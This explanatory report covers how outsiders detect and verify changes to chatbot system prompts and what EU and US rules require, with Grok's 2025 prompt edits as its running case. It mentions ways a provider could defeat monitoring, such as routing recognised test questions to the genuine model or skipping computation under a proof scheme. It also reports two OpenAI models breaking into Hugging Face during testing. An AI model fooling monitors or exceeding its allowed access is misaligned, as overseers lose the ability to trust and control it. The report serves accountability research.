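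*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents Stability Monitor, a system that sends an LLM endpoint a fixed set of questions every few hours. To help reduce false alarms from frequent testing, it adds up the evidence of a change over successive checks and raises an alarm only when the total passes a threshold.

In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had one model hold ordinary conversations with various chatbots. They then used a trained classifier to judge whether two conversations came from the same model with the same system prompt.

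Several of these studies report AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen changed case higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the method separates the two groups perfectly.

| Method | Data for each check | Result | Were prompt changes tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues) | A few one-token replies; $0.14 a year for hourly checks | AUC 0.915 | No |
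| Near-tied prompts (Chauvin and colleagues) | 15 one-token replies; $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUC 0.90 | No |
| Stability Monitor (Leshin and colleagues) | 800 very short replies | Caught all five kinds of change, but a slight change in randomness took 18 checks | No |
| Repeated open questions (Kröger and Barkett) | Many answers to a handful of questions | Caught 444 of 454 changed prompts and wrongly flagged 5 of 196 unchanged ones | Yes |
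| Ordinary conversations (White and colleagues) | 50 conversations with each chatbot | AUC 0.94, or 0.77 with one conversation each | Yes |

The two cheapest methods have also found changes in live services. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to check 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and identified 37 suspected changes. One affected the API for Grok 4. Its cause is unknown because xAI did not reply to the researchers' questions that summer about suspected changes. The researchers found no changes in 19 OpenAI services, which suggests that a provider can keep a model quite stable if it wants to.

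Researchers used near-tied prompts to monitor 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model. The analysis counted a change as lasting only if it persisted for at least four days, so it would have excluded the Grok edits of May and July 2025 even if it had covered the bot on X.

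### Why prompt edits are harder to catch

Both of Chauvin's papers cite Grok's three prompt incidents of 2025 as a reason to monitor AI services, and both list prompt edits among the changes to be detected. But their controlled tests changed only model weights, and their live monitoring used APIs, where requests don't include the X bot's system prompt. Even a perfect record of Grok's API could therefore have missed the edits of May and July. Similarly, a new prompt for the Claude apps doesn't change Claude's API.

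To monitor an app's prompt, a researcher has to ask questions in the app itself. Apps generally return only text and don't let users reduce the randomness of the answers, which rules out the cheapest methods. They also add search results, which can change from hour to hour. The researcher is left with methods like those in the last two rows of the table, which cost much more per check.

The prompts that White and colleagues compared differed a good deal in role and style. The researchers also tested small edits in an easier task, in which a classifier had already seen labelled conversations for both prompts. The classifier could tell a prompt from a summary of at most two sentences nearly 99% of the time. Its accuracy fell below 80% for a paraphrase, which matters little because a paraphrase leaves the rules unchanged. Accuracy also fell below 80% when the researchers kept only the first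 and last sentences of the prompt, an edit that could remove most of a chatbot's rules.

Whether outsiders can detect a changed prompt by testing a chatbot depends heavily on the questions they ask. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, a study intended to help companies recognise stolen copies of their prompts, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 24% of the variation in a model's answers on average. For mathematics problems it explained 43%, because different prompts led to different ways of showing the steps. For general knowledge questions, most of which have one right answer, it explained less than 2%, so a researcher who tests a chatbot with such questions could miss a complete rewrite of its prompt.

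A change in style can also make it hard to tell whether the underlying rules are the same. On one task with short answers, Chen and colleagues could recognise a copied prompt almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. Adding a single sentence before the copy to ask for a formal tone reduced the AUC to 0.55, close to chance. To someone monitoring a chatbot, a harmless edit about tone can therefore look as large as a completely new set of rules.

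Unchanged answers are weak evidence that a prompt is unchanged. Grok's February 2025 instruction applied to sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. A tester who asked a fixed set of questions about medicine or history might well have missed it, although Kröger and Barkett found that some edits also affect answers on other subjects.

### A difference does not name its cause

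A change in any component, including the hardware, can set off an alarm. In December 2025 Stability Monitor raised an alarm about a model at the provider Parasail, although neither the model nor its instructions had changed. Parasail's staff confirmed that they had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. *You've Changed* (2025), which presents another detection method, acknowledges that the method cannot determine what caused a change.

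Outsiders can narrow down why a model's answers changed by comparing the products that use it. If an app's answers change while those from a fixed snapshot of the same model in the API stay the same, a change to that snapshot's weights can't be the cause, but the app may have switched to another snapshot. A similar comparison between the X bot and the private Grok tab helped narrow down the cause of the July 2025 posts.

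A researcher could also test a published prompt by comparing answers from the API and the app. For Claude Opus 5, they would place Anthropic's published text before a set of questions in the API, then ask the same questions in the app with web search off. Closely matching answers would make it more likely that the app uses that text. Differences would be harder to interpret, since the app could be adding one of its unpublished blocks or using another snapshot.

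All of these tests depend on the company treating the researcher like any other user. Cai and colleagues note that a provider can recognise familiar test questions and send them to the genuine model. A provider could do the same with prompts, although Chauvin and colleagues say this could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage its reputation if discovered. Ordinary product decisions can also prevent some tests. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there.

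### Hashes, labels and logs

Since answers are indirect evidence of the prompt, it would be better to tie each reply to the prompt that produced it. The simplest tool is a content hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a different one. If a company publishes the hash of its prompt today and the text next month, anyone can check that the text is the same one the company hashed.

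If a company published a plain hash of a secret prompt, someone with a leaked copy could compute its hash and learn whether the leak is genuine. A commitment avoids this by mixing random data into the calculation. As *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains, a commitment reveals nothing about the hidden content, but whoever made it can't later claim that it stood for something else. A company that wants to delay publication of a safeguard could publish the commitment on the day of the edit and reveal the wording and the random data a month later.

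Neither a hash nor a commitment shows which file the chatbot is using. A company could publish the hash of a harmless prompt and run a different one. The hosting company Replicate does use hashes to identify the models it serves, and it keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest link of this kind in their sample, and they found no equivalent at any other provider or host they examined.

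The next step is to put a version label in every reply. OpenAI's API has included one, called system_fingerprint. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of it for six model names over two months. The label wasn't stable enough to identify one system for any of the names, including those of dated snapshots. Users can't tell from a label that changes this often whether the rules have changed.

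If the company also digitally signs the label, anyone can verify that the label came from the company and that nobody has altered it since. A user with a signed reply could then prove which version the company said it was using. But Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is still a statement by the party under suspicion.

A company can also sign a wrong label by mistake. If xAI's software had taken the label from the prompt template in July 2025, every antisemitic reply could have carried a valid signature for a prompt without the eleven extra instructions. *AEX* (2026) proposes a protocol that comes closer to what was needed. The protocol attaches a hash of the user's request, a hash of the reply, and optionally a hash of the request that the service actually ran after rewriting it. This would expose an accidental addition only if the software computed the third hash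 after all the instructions were in place.

A public log can protect the history of these records. In an append-only log, each new entry includes a hash that depends on all the earlier ones, so changing or deleting an old entry changes every hash after it, and anyone who kept a copy of a recent hash would notice. Browser makers already rely on public logs like this for the certificates that identify websites. xAI's GitHub repository has part of this property because Git identifies each commit by a hash of its content, as Ristea and Mavroudis note. But a log protects only what someone has entered, so it would reveal a rewrite of xAI's July 6 commit but not that the July 7 addition was missing.

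### Evidence from the hardware

Hardware attestation is stronger because the evidence comes from a chip instead of the company's own software. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's operating system. The chip computes a hash of the code and data loaded into this area and signs a report containing the hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A user can check the signature and compare the hash with one published by the company or an auditor.

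In *Attestable Audits* (2025), an auditor runs safety tests inside such an environment, and the results include hashes of the model's weights and code. When users later receive replies, they also receive evidence that they are using the audited model. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) combines attestation with a public record. Its software refuses to load model files whose hashes don't match a fixed list, and it checks the identity of the ledger it connects to.

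Attestation would reveal a swapped prompt file if the hash covered that file, but the hash covers only what is inside the protected area. xAI said the July update affected code "upstream" of the bot. If the chip had attested only the program that runs the model, the eleven instructions would have looked like ordinary input. To detect such a change, the protected area would also have to contain the software that assembles the prompt. The hash would then cover that software and the prompt template rather than the finished prompt, which differs between users.

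A valid attestation also doesn't show that the rules are good or authorized. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a trusted environment runs whatever code it receives. If an owner ordered a biased instruction and the company published its hash, attestation would confirm that the chatbot was using that instruction.

The speed penalty seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced total output by about 3% and delayed the first token by 16%. Song objects that users must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the method doesn't extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

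Few users can get such evidence today. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon both sell cloud machines with trusted execution environments, but neither offers attested replies through its API for Gemini or Bedrock models.

Song proposes to replace trust in a chip with a mathematical proof. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden prompt and other settings. It then attaches to each reply a zero-knowledge proof that the calculation was consistent with the commitment, without revealing what was committed. If the provider edited the prompt, it would have to publish a new commitment or its proofs would fail. The public would learn when each change happened even if it never saw the text, though the new commitment alone wouldn't show whether the company had changed the prompt or the weights.

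The proof checks only a random sample of the calculation, so at its default settings a provider could skip almost half of the work and still pass. It checks the hidden prompt directly, regardless of the sample. Verifying a proof takes an ordinary processor about a hundredth of a second. Producing one took 450 seconds on a graphics chip for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind ChatGPT or Grok, so the method is still a research prototype.

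### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall measured how much of this evidence companies provide. Their Silent Updates Scorecard uses 29 questions to rate nine AI providers on subjects such as version names, changelogs, safety evaluations and support for outside monitoring. The maximum score is 37 because some questions are worth several points. The mean score was 16.4 (44.4%). OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each scored 15, AI21 scored 12 and Meta scored 8.

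The most useful part of the study follows what the researchers call the chain of custody. An outsider should be able to start with a reply, identify the exact version that produced it, and find the safety evaluation and usage policy for that version. The chain breaks at every provider:

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that users can request | 5 of 9 |
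| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match an API reply to the evaluated version | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy for a specific model version | 0 of 9 |
| The dated snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". OpenAI's API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results, so API users can't tell whether those results apply to the model they're using.

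Anthropic is the only provider that names the evaluated snapshot, and it gets partial credit. Some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Users also have to take Anthropic's word that the API serves the named snapshot. Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, but they don't give outsiders a way to connect those results to the running service.

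The scores are less certain than the missing links. One person did all the scoring, and a coauthor checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently. The paper is also inconsistent about how many providers document changes in the behaviour of individual models, giving the number as four in words and as three in the brackets that follow.

The scorecard doesn't measure the content of system prompts, because outsiders can't inspect the ones in use. This helps explain how OpenAI can come first without publishing ChatGPT's prompt. Readers also can't tell from xAI's score that its public prompts stopped changing in November 2025. A company could score well and still run a prompt that differs from its published one.

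Researchers who run their own tests to fill these gaps may break a contract. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere explicitly prohibits it in some cases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, which could cover some tests. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press reports. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would treat a university the same way. Still, a researcher who sends a chatbot hundreds of questions an hour needs the company's permission to continue. Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for tests done in good faith and in the public interest.

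## What does the law require when developer rules change?

Neither the European Union nor the United States appears to have a general law that requires a company to tell the public when it edits a chatbot's system prompt. Some rules let a regulator or a government buyer see the prompt, and California makes companies publish changes to a different document. In December 2026, these duties come closest:

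| Rule | Who discloses what | To whom | When | Does a prompt edit trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: model reports | Companies that signed its safety chapter report on their most advanced models, including the system prompt | The EU's AI Office | Before release, after certain material changes, and usually every six months | Only if the edit undermines the company's case that the model's risks are acceptable |
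| EU Code of Practice: incident reports | The same companies describe serious incidents and their causes | The AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Only if the edit leads to serious harm |
| California's frontier AI law | Large developers publish a modified safety framework and a justification | The public | Within 30 days | No |
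| US federal purchasing guidance | Companies that sell language models to agencies provide information on system prompts, if asked | The agency | Before the purchase, and later if the contract requires it | Not by itself |
| US Energy Department contracts | Contractors announce certain material changes, and describe system prompts on request | The department | Before the change | Only if the edit changes safety policies or content moderation |

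### The system prompt in Europe's Code of Practice

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Chatbots must tell users that they are talking to an AI, but a company can do that without revealing any of the chatbot's instructions.

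The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, mentions system prompts. The European Commission published it on July 10, 2025, two days after Grok's antisemitic posts. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant chapter, which covers only the most advanced models. Under Measure 7.1, a company that has signed this chapter must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on each such model by the time it releases the model. The report must specify how the company intends the model to operate, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and "the system prompt".

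Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that companies must submit the prompts for all of their own products that use a model, although the Code's wording suggests that each model has only one prompt. Grok 4's chat prompt, for example, told the model to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on certain political questions, but its API prompt did not. A regulator who saw only one of these prompts could misjudge the risk of manipulation.

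Chan also relies on a passage in the Code's introduction about considering the software around a model. But the same passage describes the chapter as relevant only to providers of models and "not AI systems", so a company could argue for a narrower reading. Chan suggests that even then, the AI Office could probably request the other prompts under Measure 10.1, which covers how a company builds its model into products.

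On Chan's reading, a company generally doesn't have to submit prompts that other businesses write for its model. This could leave a gap for products such as Grok Bot, which Musk said would use Claude for some tasks. Anthropic's report on Claude would not include the prompt that Musk's company wrote for Claude, and neither would the reports Musk's company submits on its own models.

### Which edits require a new report

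The Code defines a system prompt as text that a model receives "before a user interaction begins". Chan concludes from this that the prompts in a report must match those in use. If Chan is right, every edit to a prompt makes the report inaccurate, but Measure 7.6, the Code's rule on updates, doesn't require a new report after every edit.

Before release, a company must justify its judgment that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, its access to tools, or how products use it. The Code specifies four risks that companies must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

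A spelling correction doesn't require an update, and deleting an instruction to refuse questions about biological weapons probably does. Political instructions are harder to classify. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. A hidden instruction to promote a political claim to millions of people might fit that description. But the company judges this first, and it could decide that one instruction doesn't change its overall assessment.

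If a deliberate change to a model requires an updated risk assessment and report, the company must finish both before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. After approving the new report internally, the company normally has five business days to give it to the AI Office. This procedure suits a new model much better than frequent prompt edits.

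Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed. Each new report needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the report has changed. Because updates can be six months apart, instructions as short-lived as Grok's faulty ones of 2025 might never appear in a report.

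The public sees even less, because under Measure 10.2 companies publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The measure does not specifically require them to publish the prompt.

### What xAI signed and who can enforce it

The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. On July 31, 2025, xAI said it would sign the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that xAI signed only that chapter, so the company must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

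The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) commits companies to keeping their model documentation up to date and sharing relevant information with businesses that build on their models. xAI's partial signature still covers the system prompt because Measure 7.1 is in the safety chapter.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, and the Commission expects them to explain how they do so, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. Chan therefore thinks the Code will influence them too.

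The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

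The EU also amended the Act that summer through Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising both AI products that a company builds on its own model and AI built into very large online platforms. The Grok bot on X would normally qualify on both grounds. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the change in supervision to August 2, 2026.

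Abraham and Bucknall found that most legal obligations apply to the model, while companies often make changes in the system around it. The amendment addresses part of this problem by giving one regulator responsibility for both, so a company can't easily send questions about a prompt to a different authority. But having one regulator doesn't create a duty to report each edit.

Chan suggests that the AI Office check whether a submitted prompt is the one in use by asking the company, comparing the text with leaked prompts, and requesting documents on how the company prevents unauthorized changes. The last suggestion is the most useful for cases like Grok's, because in July 2025 xAI might have submitted, in good faith, a prompt without the eleven old instructions.

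Outsiders can also prompt an investigation. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that anyone can complain to the Commission about suspected violations in the area that only the AI Office oversees. People who work with AI providers can use a confidential channel, so an engineer who received an improper instruction could report it there. The article also quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped draft the Act. He objected that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in July 2026.

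### California's thirty days

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Zhu explains that a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. This is the only duty in the table that requires companies to tell the public about a change.

The legal requirement doesn't cover prompts, because they are not part of a safety framework. xAI could rewrite every line of Grok's prompt without changing its framework. Prompts would matter only indirectly, for example if a company promised in its framework to publish all prompts and then deleted that promise.

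The Act separately requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a new system prompt would be very unlikely to count as a new version.

Even if California extended the thirty-day rule to prompts, readers might not learn exactly what had changed. The law requires a justification but not a list of every change, and companies' accounts often omit material changes. The law also doesn't define "material modification". Anthropic has gone somewhat further than the law requires by promising a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update to its Frontier Compliance Framework.

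### What US agencies can ask their suppliers

The US government has rules on system prompts for the AI it buys. On July 23, 2025, about two weeks after Grok praised Hitler, President Trump signed an executive order on political bias in language models. The order's examples of bias all concern diversity, such as a model that changed the race of historical figures in pictures, and it doesn't mention Grok.

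*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order printed in the Federal Register, limits federal agencies to models that are truthful and politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A supplier can meet this openness requirement by disclosing either its system prompt or other documents. A company could apparently keep a slanted instruction as long as users had easy access to it.

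*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance from the director of the White House budget office, requires agencies to request four things from every supplier of a language model: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guides for users and a way to report bad answers. System prompts are in an optional second group, for agencies that decide they need more information. Vought notes that agencies may need it for chatbots that serve the public.

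A footnote in the guidance advises agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when a supplier adds features or components. It does not make this compulsory or mention prompt edits. The guidance expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) describes a standard contract clause that has applied since May 2026. The clause requires suppliers to give advance written notice of material changes that are reasonably likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of a model's answers. It covers changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies and content moderation settings, but doesn't list system prompts. A supplier might therefore have to report a new safety rule in a prompt, but could argue that the clause doesn't cover a new instruction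 about tone or politics.

If the department separately asks about prompts, a contractor must provide "information sufficient to describe" the system prompts that materially affect the model, which might be a summary instead of the text. If a contractor violates the clause and doesn't fix the problem, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. The clause doesn't apply to the companies that operate the department's laboratories, among other exceptions.

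The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for many agencies, has proposed its own contract clause. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the June 2026 draft would require suppliers to ensure that their AI is unbiased, where the earlier version required only commercial efforts to do so. But the draft exempts trade secrets from its documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and a supplier might claim that its prompt is a trade secret. The clause was still a proposal on August 3, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

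Under all of these rules, the buyer gets the information but the public does not. A journalist could request an agency's documents under freedom of information law, but that law exempts trade secrets.

### Promises to the public

A company that volunteers to be open can expose itself to legal risk, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. It generally considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices.

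xAI took such a risk when it promised to keep Grok's public prompts up to date, a commitment that the Future of Life Institute recorded. The updates have since stopped, but that doesn't prove deception. The company may have meant the promise when it made it, and a regulator would have to show that it mattered to customers. The survey by Neumann and colleagues doesn't settle this, because the researchers didn't ask whether users would choose a different chatbot for its openness.

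The case would be stronger if the company had kept presenting the old files as Grok's current instructions, because anyone who relied on them would have had false information about the product. No US authority appears to have brought a case over Grok's prompts on these grounds.

This kind of law also gives companies some incentive not to make promises. OpenAI has never promised to publish ChatGPT's complete system prompt, so it can't break that promise. It has committed to "further transparency", but that is vaguer and would be much harder to enforce.

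### What authorities did about Grok in 2025

Governments responded mainly to Grok's July posts. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. Blocking posts can limit the harm in one country, but it doesn't reveal the instructions behind them.

The letter that members of the U.S. Congress sent to Musk in July didn't legally oblige xAI to answer, though a committee subpoena would have.

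The EU could not yet use the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which took effect on August 2. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already applied to X. It requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Editing an existing bot's prompt would probably not count as introducing a new feature, but the yearly assessment could still cover the edit's effects.

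No authority appears to have published findings on who changed Grok's instructions in February or May, or on how the old instructions returned in July.

### The edit of May 14 under today's rules

Suppose the rules of December 2026 had applied on May 14, 2025, the day of the South Africa edit.

The Code's duty to report a deliberate change before release would have helped little, because xAI says it hadn't approved the edit. Afterwards, the company would have had to decide whether the episode undermined its risk assessment. If xAI had argued that removing the instruction solved the problem, the AI Office could reasonably have replied that someone who can secretly add a political instruction can presumably also delete a safety rule, so the failure of the review process matters even if the replies did little harm. Chan similarly suggests that controls on prompt edits could count as safety measures.

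The duty to report serious incidents would have been more useful if it had applied. It covers deaths, serious harm to health or property, major disruption of infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The May replies probably wouldn't have qualified, particularly since many didn't endorse the genocide claim. The antisemitic posts of July would have been a stronger case.

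If the May edit had qualified as a violation of fundamental rights, and xAI had learned of it that day, the company's first report would have been due by May 29. That report would have had to give the start and end of the incident, or best estimates of them, and the chain of events that led to it. Assuming xAI had resolved the problem on May 15, a final report with an analysis of the cause would have been due by July 14. The AI Office would have had information that xAI has never made public, including when the edit ended. But the Code doesn't require the company or the Office to publish these reports.

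California's law would have required nothing, because the edit didn't change a safety framework. Federal purchasing rules would not have applied either, because the edit affected a public bot on X. If the edit had also affected a version of Grok the Energy Department used, it would probably have broken the contract's neutrality rule. The contractor could not have given advance notice of an edit it didn't know about, but the department could have asked about the prompt afterwards.

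xAI did not promise to publish its prompts until after the May 2025 edit, so that edit could not break the promise. A similar unannounced edit today could, and the Federal Trade Commission could ask why the change was missing from the public files, though it would first have to learn of the change from someone other than xAI.

The public would therefore most likely learn of the edit from users who noticed odd answers, as it did in 2025, when people asked about baseball and got an answer about South Africa. European users could now also file a complaint, and the AI Office could demand documents from the company. A less visible edit, like the one in February, would be less likely to lead to a complaint.
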